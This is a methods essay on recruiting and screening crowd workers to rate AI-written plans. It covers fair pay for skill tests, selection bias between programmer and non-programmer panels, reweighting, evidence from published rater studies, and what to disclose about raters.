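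Incentives probably explain much of the rest. Ebert and colleagues suggest that workers who need money have a reason to tick another box on their profiles. Someone who took one programming course years ago may decide that it counts as programming experience. Workers are still responsible for exaggerating, but researchers who pay for a skill without checking it should expect many workers to claim it.

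The lab usually cannot tell which explanation applies to a given applicant, so it should pay those who fail the test and never reject their submissions over what may be an honest mistake. Clearer questions would prevent some of these mistakes. Tahaei and Vaniea want platforms to ask about years of software development instead of "programming skills". The lab can also ask, "Have you written a program in the past year? What did it do?"

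### Whether to disclose the entry criteria

Reid and colleagues stated their requirements in the study description, and nearly half of the eligible people then said they knew Node.js. A researcher could reasonably conclude that hiding the criteria is better, because applicants have less reason to lie if they don't know which answer leads to the paid work. The researcher could ask which of ten skills they have without saying which one the study needs.

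Hiding a study's technical requirements wastes the time of honest people who would not have applied if they had known them, and it helps only if the researcher relies on what applicants say about their own skills. Telling people that a study requires Node.js does not enable them to read Node.js code, so a lab that tests the skill can disclose the requirement and keep only the test questions secret. The lab should also say how long the test takes, what it pays and roughly how many people pass, so that applicants can decide whether to take it.

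### Paying for the test

If the lab required all 50 of its raters to pass a test as selective as Reid's, which 55 of 428 people passed, it would need about 389 applicants. At five minutes each, they would spend about 32 hours on the test. Paying them for that time would cost about $486 at $15 an hour, the rate in the lab's first budget, or $551 at the $17 an hour it now pays.

If the lab didn't pay for the test, it would still pay $1,500 for 100 hours of judging, but the applicants would have worked for 132 hours, so their average wage would drop from $15 to about $11.33 an hour. The loss would fall mostly on rejected applicants. A successful rater would earn $14.40 an hour with the test included, while the 339 others would earn nothing for a combined 28 hours of work.

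The cost depends heavily on the pass rate. The table assumes a five-minute test, paid at $15 an hour.

| Test | Pass rate | Applicants for 50 raters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues: Node.js | 13% | 389 | $486 |
| Tahaei and Vaniea: five general questions, all correct | 27% | 185 | $231 |
| Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues: code in images, plus security experience | 41% | 123 | $154 |
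| Alami and colleagues: written comment on software quality | 48% | 105 | $131 |
| Danilova and colleagues: at least as good as the weakest known programmer | 58% | 86 | $108 |

The figures in the first row may be too low because they leave out the people Reid and colleagues counted as ineligible. If the lab has to pay them too, it would need about $773 for 618 applicants.

Alami and colleagues advise paying no more for screening than Prolific's recommended £9 an hour, because higher pay would attract unqualified people, but they also report that unqualified people applied whatever the screening paid. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues offered less than that limit, paying £0.30 for about three minutes, or £6 an hour, which is Prolific's current minimum.

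The lab can avoid much of this expense in its main study, because it wants 25 programmers and 25 people who cannot program. It can pay all applicants $17 an hour to take the same short test, then invite people from both groups to sessions at the same rate of $37 each. Applicants who fail may still get a place, so they have much less reason to cheat. If 13 percent pass, the lab will need to test about 195 applicants to find 25 programmers, which will cost $276.

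The fault-finding job pays $60 an hour and does give people a reason to cheat, so its listing should be explicit:

> This ten-minute test contains several short software plans. Some have a step that cannot work. Tell us which step and what would go wrong. You do not need a degree or a job in computing. Please do not use a chatbot. We will pay you $2.83 whether or not you pass, and we will not reject your submission for wrong answers. If you pass, we will invite you to a half-hour task that pays $30.

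## Measuring how the skill requirement changes the result

Once the lab can tell programmers from other people, it can check whether admitting only programmers would change its findings. Suppose a panel of programmers chooses the new model's plan over the old model's in 70 percent of pairs. That result would not show that users in general prefer the new model, because many users cannot program and the panel includes none of them.

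The users are the study's target population, the people whose judgement it is meant to report. If the choice of whom to admit makes a study's result differ from the truth about its target population, that difference is called selection bias.

### Calculating the bias

Let *s* be the share of users who can program, *p* the rate at which programmers prefer plan A, and *q* the rate for everyone else. Support for plan A among all users is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*. A panel of programmers reports *p*, so it overstates support by:

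*p* − [*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*] = (1 − *s*)(*p* − *q*)

Suppose one user in five can program, programmers prefer plan A 70 percent of the time, and other users prefer it 45 percent of the time. Support among all users is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45, or 50 percent. A panel of only programmers would report 70 percent, which is too high by 0.8 × 25, or 20 points, and the lab would announce a clear winner between two models even though users are evenly split.

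The size of the bias depends on how many people the lab excludes and how differently they choose. If non-programmers preferred plan A 68 percent of the time, excluding them would shift the result by less than two points. If they preferred it 40 percent of the time, overall support would be 46 percent and the panel would pick the wrong winner. Hiring more programmers would not reduce the bias, because a thousand programmers would still choose plan A about 70 percent of the time.

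Mixing the two groups in the wrong proportions also causes bias. If programmers make up a share *t* of the panel, the error is (*t* − *s*)(*p* − *q*). The lab plans to recruit 25 programmers and 25 non-programmers, so pooling their answers without weighting would give 57.5 percent, 7.5 points too high.

An unreliable skill test makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two in five of the people who pass cannot program, and they choose as other non-programmers do. The result for the "programmers" would then be 60 percent instead of 70. With non-programmers at 45 percent, the lab would measure a gap of 15 points instead of 25.

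### When a gap is not a bias

If the lab is building a tool for professional programmers, those programmers are the whole target population, so *s* is 1 and the bias is zero, however differently other people choose. Adding non-programmers would make the result worse.

The formula also doesn't apply to questions of fact. Whether step 4 of a plan deletes existing bookings doesn't depend on what most users think. If 70 percent of programmers and 45 percent of other people answer correctly, the lab can use the 50 percent average to estimate how many users would notice the fault, but not to determine whether the fault exists. The lab should check which group is more accurate and prefer that group. In Hartmann's pronoun study, filtering for expertise made almost no difference to crowd workers' accuracy.

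The answer to "Which plan would you rather use?" depends on both fact and taste, and programmers may want different things from a plan than other people do. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at Microsoft that plans a spreadsheet before making it. They argue that programmers value a plan partly because it shows the technical approach, while spreadsheet users care more about whether the result is useful. Their tool therefore limits plans to seven one-sentence steps and leaves out low-level technical detail. A programmer might well reject such a plan as not detailed enough, although the study had only 24 participants and did not test this.

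The lab can distinguish the effects of missing information from differences in taste by explaining to non-programmers, in plain language, the faults that programmers found and asking them to choose again. If their support for plan A rises from 45 to 60 percent, missing information accounted for 15 points of the 25-point gap between the groups. The other ten points probably reflect different tastes, and the lab has no reason to treat the programmers' taste as correct.

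### Why reweighting cannot repair a programmers-only panel

Researchers often correct an unbalanced panel by reweighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. If the panel has 25 programmers and 25 other people, the lab can multiply the programmers' result by 0.2 and the others' by 0.8, then add the two to get the correct 50 percent.

If the lab recruits only programmers, it cannot measure *q*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so support among all users could be anywhere from 14 to 94 percent. Reweighting by another trait does not solve this. The lab could count its few female programmers more heavily until the panel matched the population's gender balance, but it would be assuming that women who program make the same choices as women who don't.

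Reweighting is possible but unreliable when a panel has only a few non-programmers. In a panel of 47 programmers and three other people, those three would receive 80 percent of the total weight, and each would count about 63 times as much as a programmer.

Successful reweighting takes a lot of data. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare AI models for the HUMAINE project. They recruited 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, collected at least 1,848 comparisons from each, and adjusted the results to match census figures. They did not sample by education or technical skill, so their weights cannot correct an imbalance in either.

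### How much results depend on who rates

HUMAINE shows that the choice of raters can change which model wins. Each rater talked to two unnamed models at once and picked the better one. On average, a model's rank among the 28 tested differed by 2.8 places between an age group and the overall result, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

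Some of that movement is chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups were similar in size, so chance probably does not explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that researchers need carefully chosen raters, but they have released the data, so others can check the result.

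Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied a more international group. (This dataset is unrelated to the 2026 *PRISM* paper, whose raters were members of a related lab.) In late 2023, they paid 1,500 people from 75 countries £9 an hour to talk to 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects, and score the replies. One model ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa.

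Kirk and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles a skill requirement. They let a panel drawn from the data choose its favourite model, then checked how well that model suited everyone else. In the US data, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by panels of 100 representative people. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population slightly better on average but were a worse fit for people who were not white. A lab could see the same pattern with plans, because the average across all users can improve while a minority is served less well.

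Neither study provides much direct evidence about plans. Petrova and colleagues classified only 2.7 percent of their conversations as project planning, and Kirk and colleagues asked for replies of no more than 50 words. But both studies give reason to doubt that any convenient group of raters can represent all users.

### Disagreement among programmers

Programmers also disagree with each other. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. Both programs in a pair solved the same problem, but one might, for example, have more explanatory comments or run more efficiently. Raters gave each pair a score from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

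The researchers recruited 73 people on Prolific who had a computer science degree and a background in software engineering. Applicants first had to identify which program in each of eight pairs had more comments, more separate parts or greater complexity, and only those with a perfect score could continue. The test took 15 minutes and paid €28 an hour, twice the €14 rate for the main task of about 90 pairs. The higher rate is unusual and generous to applicants, who could be turned away for one mistake.

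Three raters scored each pair, and any two of them differed by an average of 1.74 points. The average difference rose to 1.93 for pairs that differed in comments. If the raters had picked scores at random, with every score equally likely, it would have been 1.94. This much disagreement means that a handful of programmers cannot represent programmers in general. It isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, since all the raters had passed the test and the researchers had deliberately chosen matters of taste.

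The study had no panel of non-programmers, so it cannot show how a skill requirement changes preferences. Because the study also collected no demographic data, its institution's preliminary ethics check required no further steps, but readers cannot tell whether the 73 raters were mostly men, mostly young or mostly from one country.

A lab that uses an AI model to fill in for a missing group of raters could get wrong which program people preferred, even if the model looks like a convincing substitute in a summary chart. In this study, a small version of GPT-5 weighted the six scores roughly as the programmers did, but its score on individual pairs differed from the raters' average by an average of 1.85 points.

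Specialists judging longer texts also disagree. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two specialists who judged the same pair agreed 58 percent of the time, the rate expected if each had a 70 percent chance of choosing the more popular report.

### Comparing specialists with other people

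There is no known published study in which technical and non-technical raters compare the same AI-written plans. The 25-point gap in the lab's example is therefore only an illustration. The real gap could be close to zero, or non-programmers could like the new model more than programmers do.

Some studies have specialists judge plans without a comparison group. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people, mostly librarians and data managers, rated plans for storing and sharing research data. They rated GPT's plans higher than plans written by people, and Llama's lower. They were well qualified to judge whether a plan was complete, but the study cannot show whether scientists who had to follow the plans would rank them in the same order.

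*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compares specialists' and other people's assessments of AI advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers in which experts saw flaws. This is worrying because people may follow flawed advice as readily as good advice. But the participants were not rating correctness, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that they saw no difference between the answers.

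The study of emotional support by Kumar and colleagues (a different team from the one at Microsoft) found a more direct disagreement. In 48 percent of the conversations with a reply that the specialists considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply showed understanding or validated the other person's feelings. No two specialists disagreed in that way. The 48 percent figure overstates how far the typical crowd worker was from the specialists, since one unusual rater was enough for a conversation to count.

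These results make it plausible that programmers and other people would judge plans differently, but the lab cannot infer from them how large the difference would be, or even which plan each group would favour.

### Other traits that a skill filter changes

Screening for programmers changes the panel's demographics as well as its technical skill. About 85 percent of the people who passed Reid and colleagues' programming test were men. Requiring a computer science degree, as Mokhova and colleagues did, raises the panel's level of education by definition. Screening for programmers probably also changes the mix of countries, since some countries train many more programmers than others.

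A skill requirement may also make the panel more familiar with AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about tasks they might hand over to an AI system, and admitted only people who had used AI before. Of the respondents, 58 percent were men and 88 percent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. The study had no comparison group recruited without the requirement, so the requirement may not be the main cause of either figure.

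Familiarity with AI could affect how people judge its plans, but the evidence is mixed. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), 57 people rated their experience of programming with and without AI. The nine who had never programmed with AI gave ordinary programming the same average rating as the others, but rated AI-assisted programming about 0.8 points lower. They may have avoided AI because they already disliked it. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had used AI for a particular task wanted it to do slightly more of that task, but general familiarity with AI made no significant difference after they accounted for other factors.

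Suppose 21 of the lab's 25 programmers are men, compared with 12 of its 25 non-programmers. If the programmers like plan A more, the cause could be their skill, their gender, their experience with AI or something else. The lab can report that the programmers it recruited chose differently, but it should not conclude that learning to program changes which plan people prefer.

### Experienced AI raters in the open panel

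A panel recruited without the skill requirement still differs from ordinary users. Many people on Prolific now have a lot of practice judging AI output and may read a plan very differently from someone who just wants to use it.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) acknowledges this problem. The researchers showed 300 crowd workers AI answers written for a student who had a fact wrong, and checked whether the answers corrected the workers' own beliefs. They warn that many Prolific workers are experienced AI raters with a reason to pay attention, so real students may behave differently. English-speaking raters called a statement inaccurate only 47 percent of the time even after the AI had explicitly said it was false. Less attentive students would presumably do worse, so this limitation probably makes the main finding stronger.

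In a preference study, the direction of the bias is harder to predict. Suppose ordinary non-programmers prefer plan A 45 percent of the time, but experienced AI raters who cannot program prefer it 60 percent of the time. If the lab's second panel contains only these experienced raters, the lab will estimate that 62 percent of all users prefer plan A, when the true figure is 50 percent.

Researchers are more likely to recruit people who already use language models when they require a long record on the platform. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had 162 people judge how motivated a person or an AI system would be to do various tasks. Participants needed at least 200 previous submissions. About 24 percent of them used language models daily, and only 15 percent had rarely or never used one.

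Matching the panel to the population on a few traits may not make it representative in other ways. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) used a Prolific sample that broadly matched the country's age, gender and regional mix, but its participants still reported more use of language models than other recent surveys had found. The lab should drop any requirement for a long record, even though it may then have to exclude more raters for carelessness, and ask everyone how many AI-rating tasks they did in the past month. It should also report any difference between the choices of regulars and newcomers.

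### What the remedies cost

The lab has several ways to deal with selection bias. The easiest is to limit the claim to the people it sampled. "Programmers who passed our test preferred the new model in 70 percent of comparisons" is true even if other users disagree. This works well for a paper about programmers, but it does not help someone choosing a model for a hospital, or prevent bias in a reward model trained on the programmers' choices. People who quote the paper may also leave out who was sampled.

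If the lab has already recruited 50 programmers, it can check whether the skill requirement causes a large bias by recruiting ten more raters without it, which would cost $370 at $37 each. If these ten represent the target population, the lab can estimate overall support directly from their answers, without knowing what share of users can program. But with only ten people, the estimate of a 20-point bias would have a margin of error of about 17 points, which is precise enough to detect a very large bias but not to correct for it.

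Quotas reserve places for each group. With ten places for programmers and 40 for other people, the panel would match the users in the example, and the lab could pool the answers without reweighting. But the lab would learn little about programmers from only ten of them. Adding quotas for two genders, three age groups and two levels of education would create 24 groups, with about two people in each. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific's samples matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender, which required at least 300 people. At $37 each, such a sample would cost the lab $11,100 and still would not match the population on technical skill.

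Recruiting two panels and reporting them separately is the best choice for this lab, because it wants to know how the groups differ. Separate figures also let readers apply the results to other populations, which a pooled figure alone does not. A company whose customers are 40 percent programmers can put that share into the formula and get 55 percent, while one with 10 percent gets 47.5 percent.

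### The two-panel study

If each panel judged all 100 pairs three times, the lab would need 600 judgements, or 100 raters at six pairs each. To stay within 50 raters, the lab can use half the pairs.

1. **Define the target population.** The lab names the people it wants to describe and estimates what share can program, for example from a survey of the tool's users. If it is unsure, it chooses a range before seeing the results.
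2. **Recruit both panels in the same way.** Everyone answers the same listing, takes the same paid test and receives the same $37. The lab invites 25 people who pass, and 25 who fail and say they have not written a program in the past year. It reports how many people fit neither description.
3. **Give both panels the same work.** The lab picks 50 pairs at random and collects three judgements on each pair from each panel. It shuffles the order and hides which model wrote which plan.
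4. **Ask about background at the end.** Questions about gender or programming could influence the choices if they came first. Raters can decline to answer without losing pay.
5. **Write down the analysis in advance.** The main results are each panel's support for plan A and the gap between them. Comparisons by gender or age are only exploratory with so few people.

Recruiting the panels in different ways would make any gap between their judgments harder to interpret. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which studied lay people, law students and lawyers, recruited lay people on Prolific and lawyers through connections to school alumni, a practical way to reach them. If the groups disagree, the cause could be legal training or the difference between crowd workers and people in an alumni network. The lay sample was also more educated and more liberal than the US population.

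With screening and extra pay for slower raters, the 50 sessions cost roughly $2,430 before platform fees. The lab could also show everyone the faults that programmers found and ask them to choose again. Checking the 100 plans for faults would cost about $1,000, and two extra minutes per pair would add $170 in pay.

If the panels chose at the rates in the example, the results would look like this:

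| Result | Support for plan A | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 70% | ±9 points |
| Non-programmers | 45% | ±10 points |
| Gap between the panels | 25 points | ±13 points |
| All users, if 10% can program | 47.5% | ±9 points |
| All users, if 20% can program | 50% | ±8 points |
| All users, if 40% can program | 55% | ±7 points |

The margins allow for some similarity between one rater's six answers (a correlation of 0.1) but not for the choice of pairs, so a different set of 50 pairs could move the results outside these margins.

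A study this size would probably detect a 25-point gap, but it would miss a 10-point gap about 70% of the time. The lab would need nearly 200 raters to detect a 10-point gap 80% of the time. Their sessions would cost about $7,200, and screening would add roughly $1,060. If the smaller study finds no significant gap, the lab should report the margin of error and avoid concluding that technical skill makes no difference.

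### What to disclose about the raters

Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, recommend choosing raters with the people whom a model will affect in mind. They also suggest publishing summary statistics on raters' backgrounds, and individual answers alongside majority verdicts. Most conference checklists ask for less detail than a reader needs to judge selection bias. A preference study that screens for skill should report:

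- the target population, the exact question and the share of that population thought to have the skill
- where and when the researchers recruited each panel, with every platform filter and any minimum approval rate or number of past submissions
- the screening test, its pass mark, and how many people took it, passed it and left before finishing
- what each panel earned, and whether people who failed the test received pay
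- the number of raters and judgements in each panel, and how many the researchers excluded and why
- each panel's gender, age, education, country, use of AI and experience of rating AI output
- results for each panel before any pooling, how often raters within a panel disagreed, and any weights used

Some of these details could identify people. If only one woman passed the programming test, a table of results by gender would reveal her answers to anyone who knew she took part. The lab can publish totals for each panel, merge very small groups, and release individual judgements labelled only with the rater's panel. Kirk and colleagues released more detail, linking each rating to a detailed profile under a code instead of a name. They had the raters' consent and banned attempts to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Their profiles let other researchers compare many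 kinds of people. A 50-person study gains much less from releasing profiles, because its groups are too small for most comparisons and its raters are easier to recognise.
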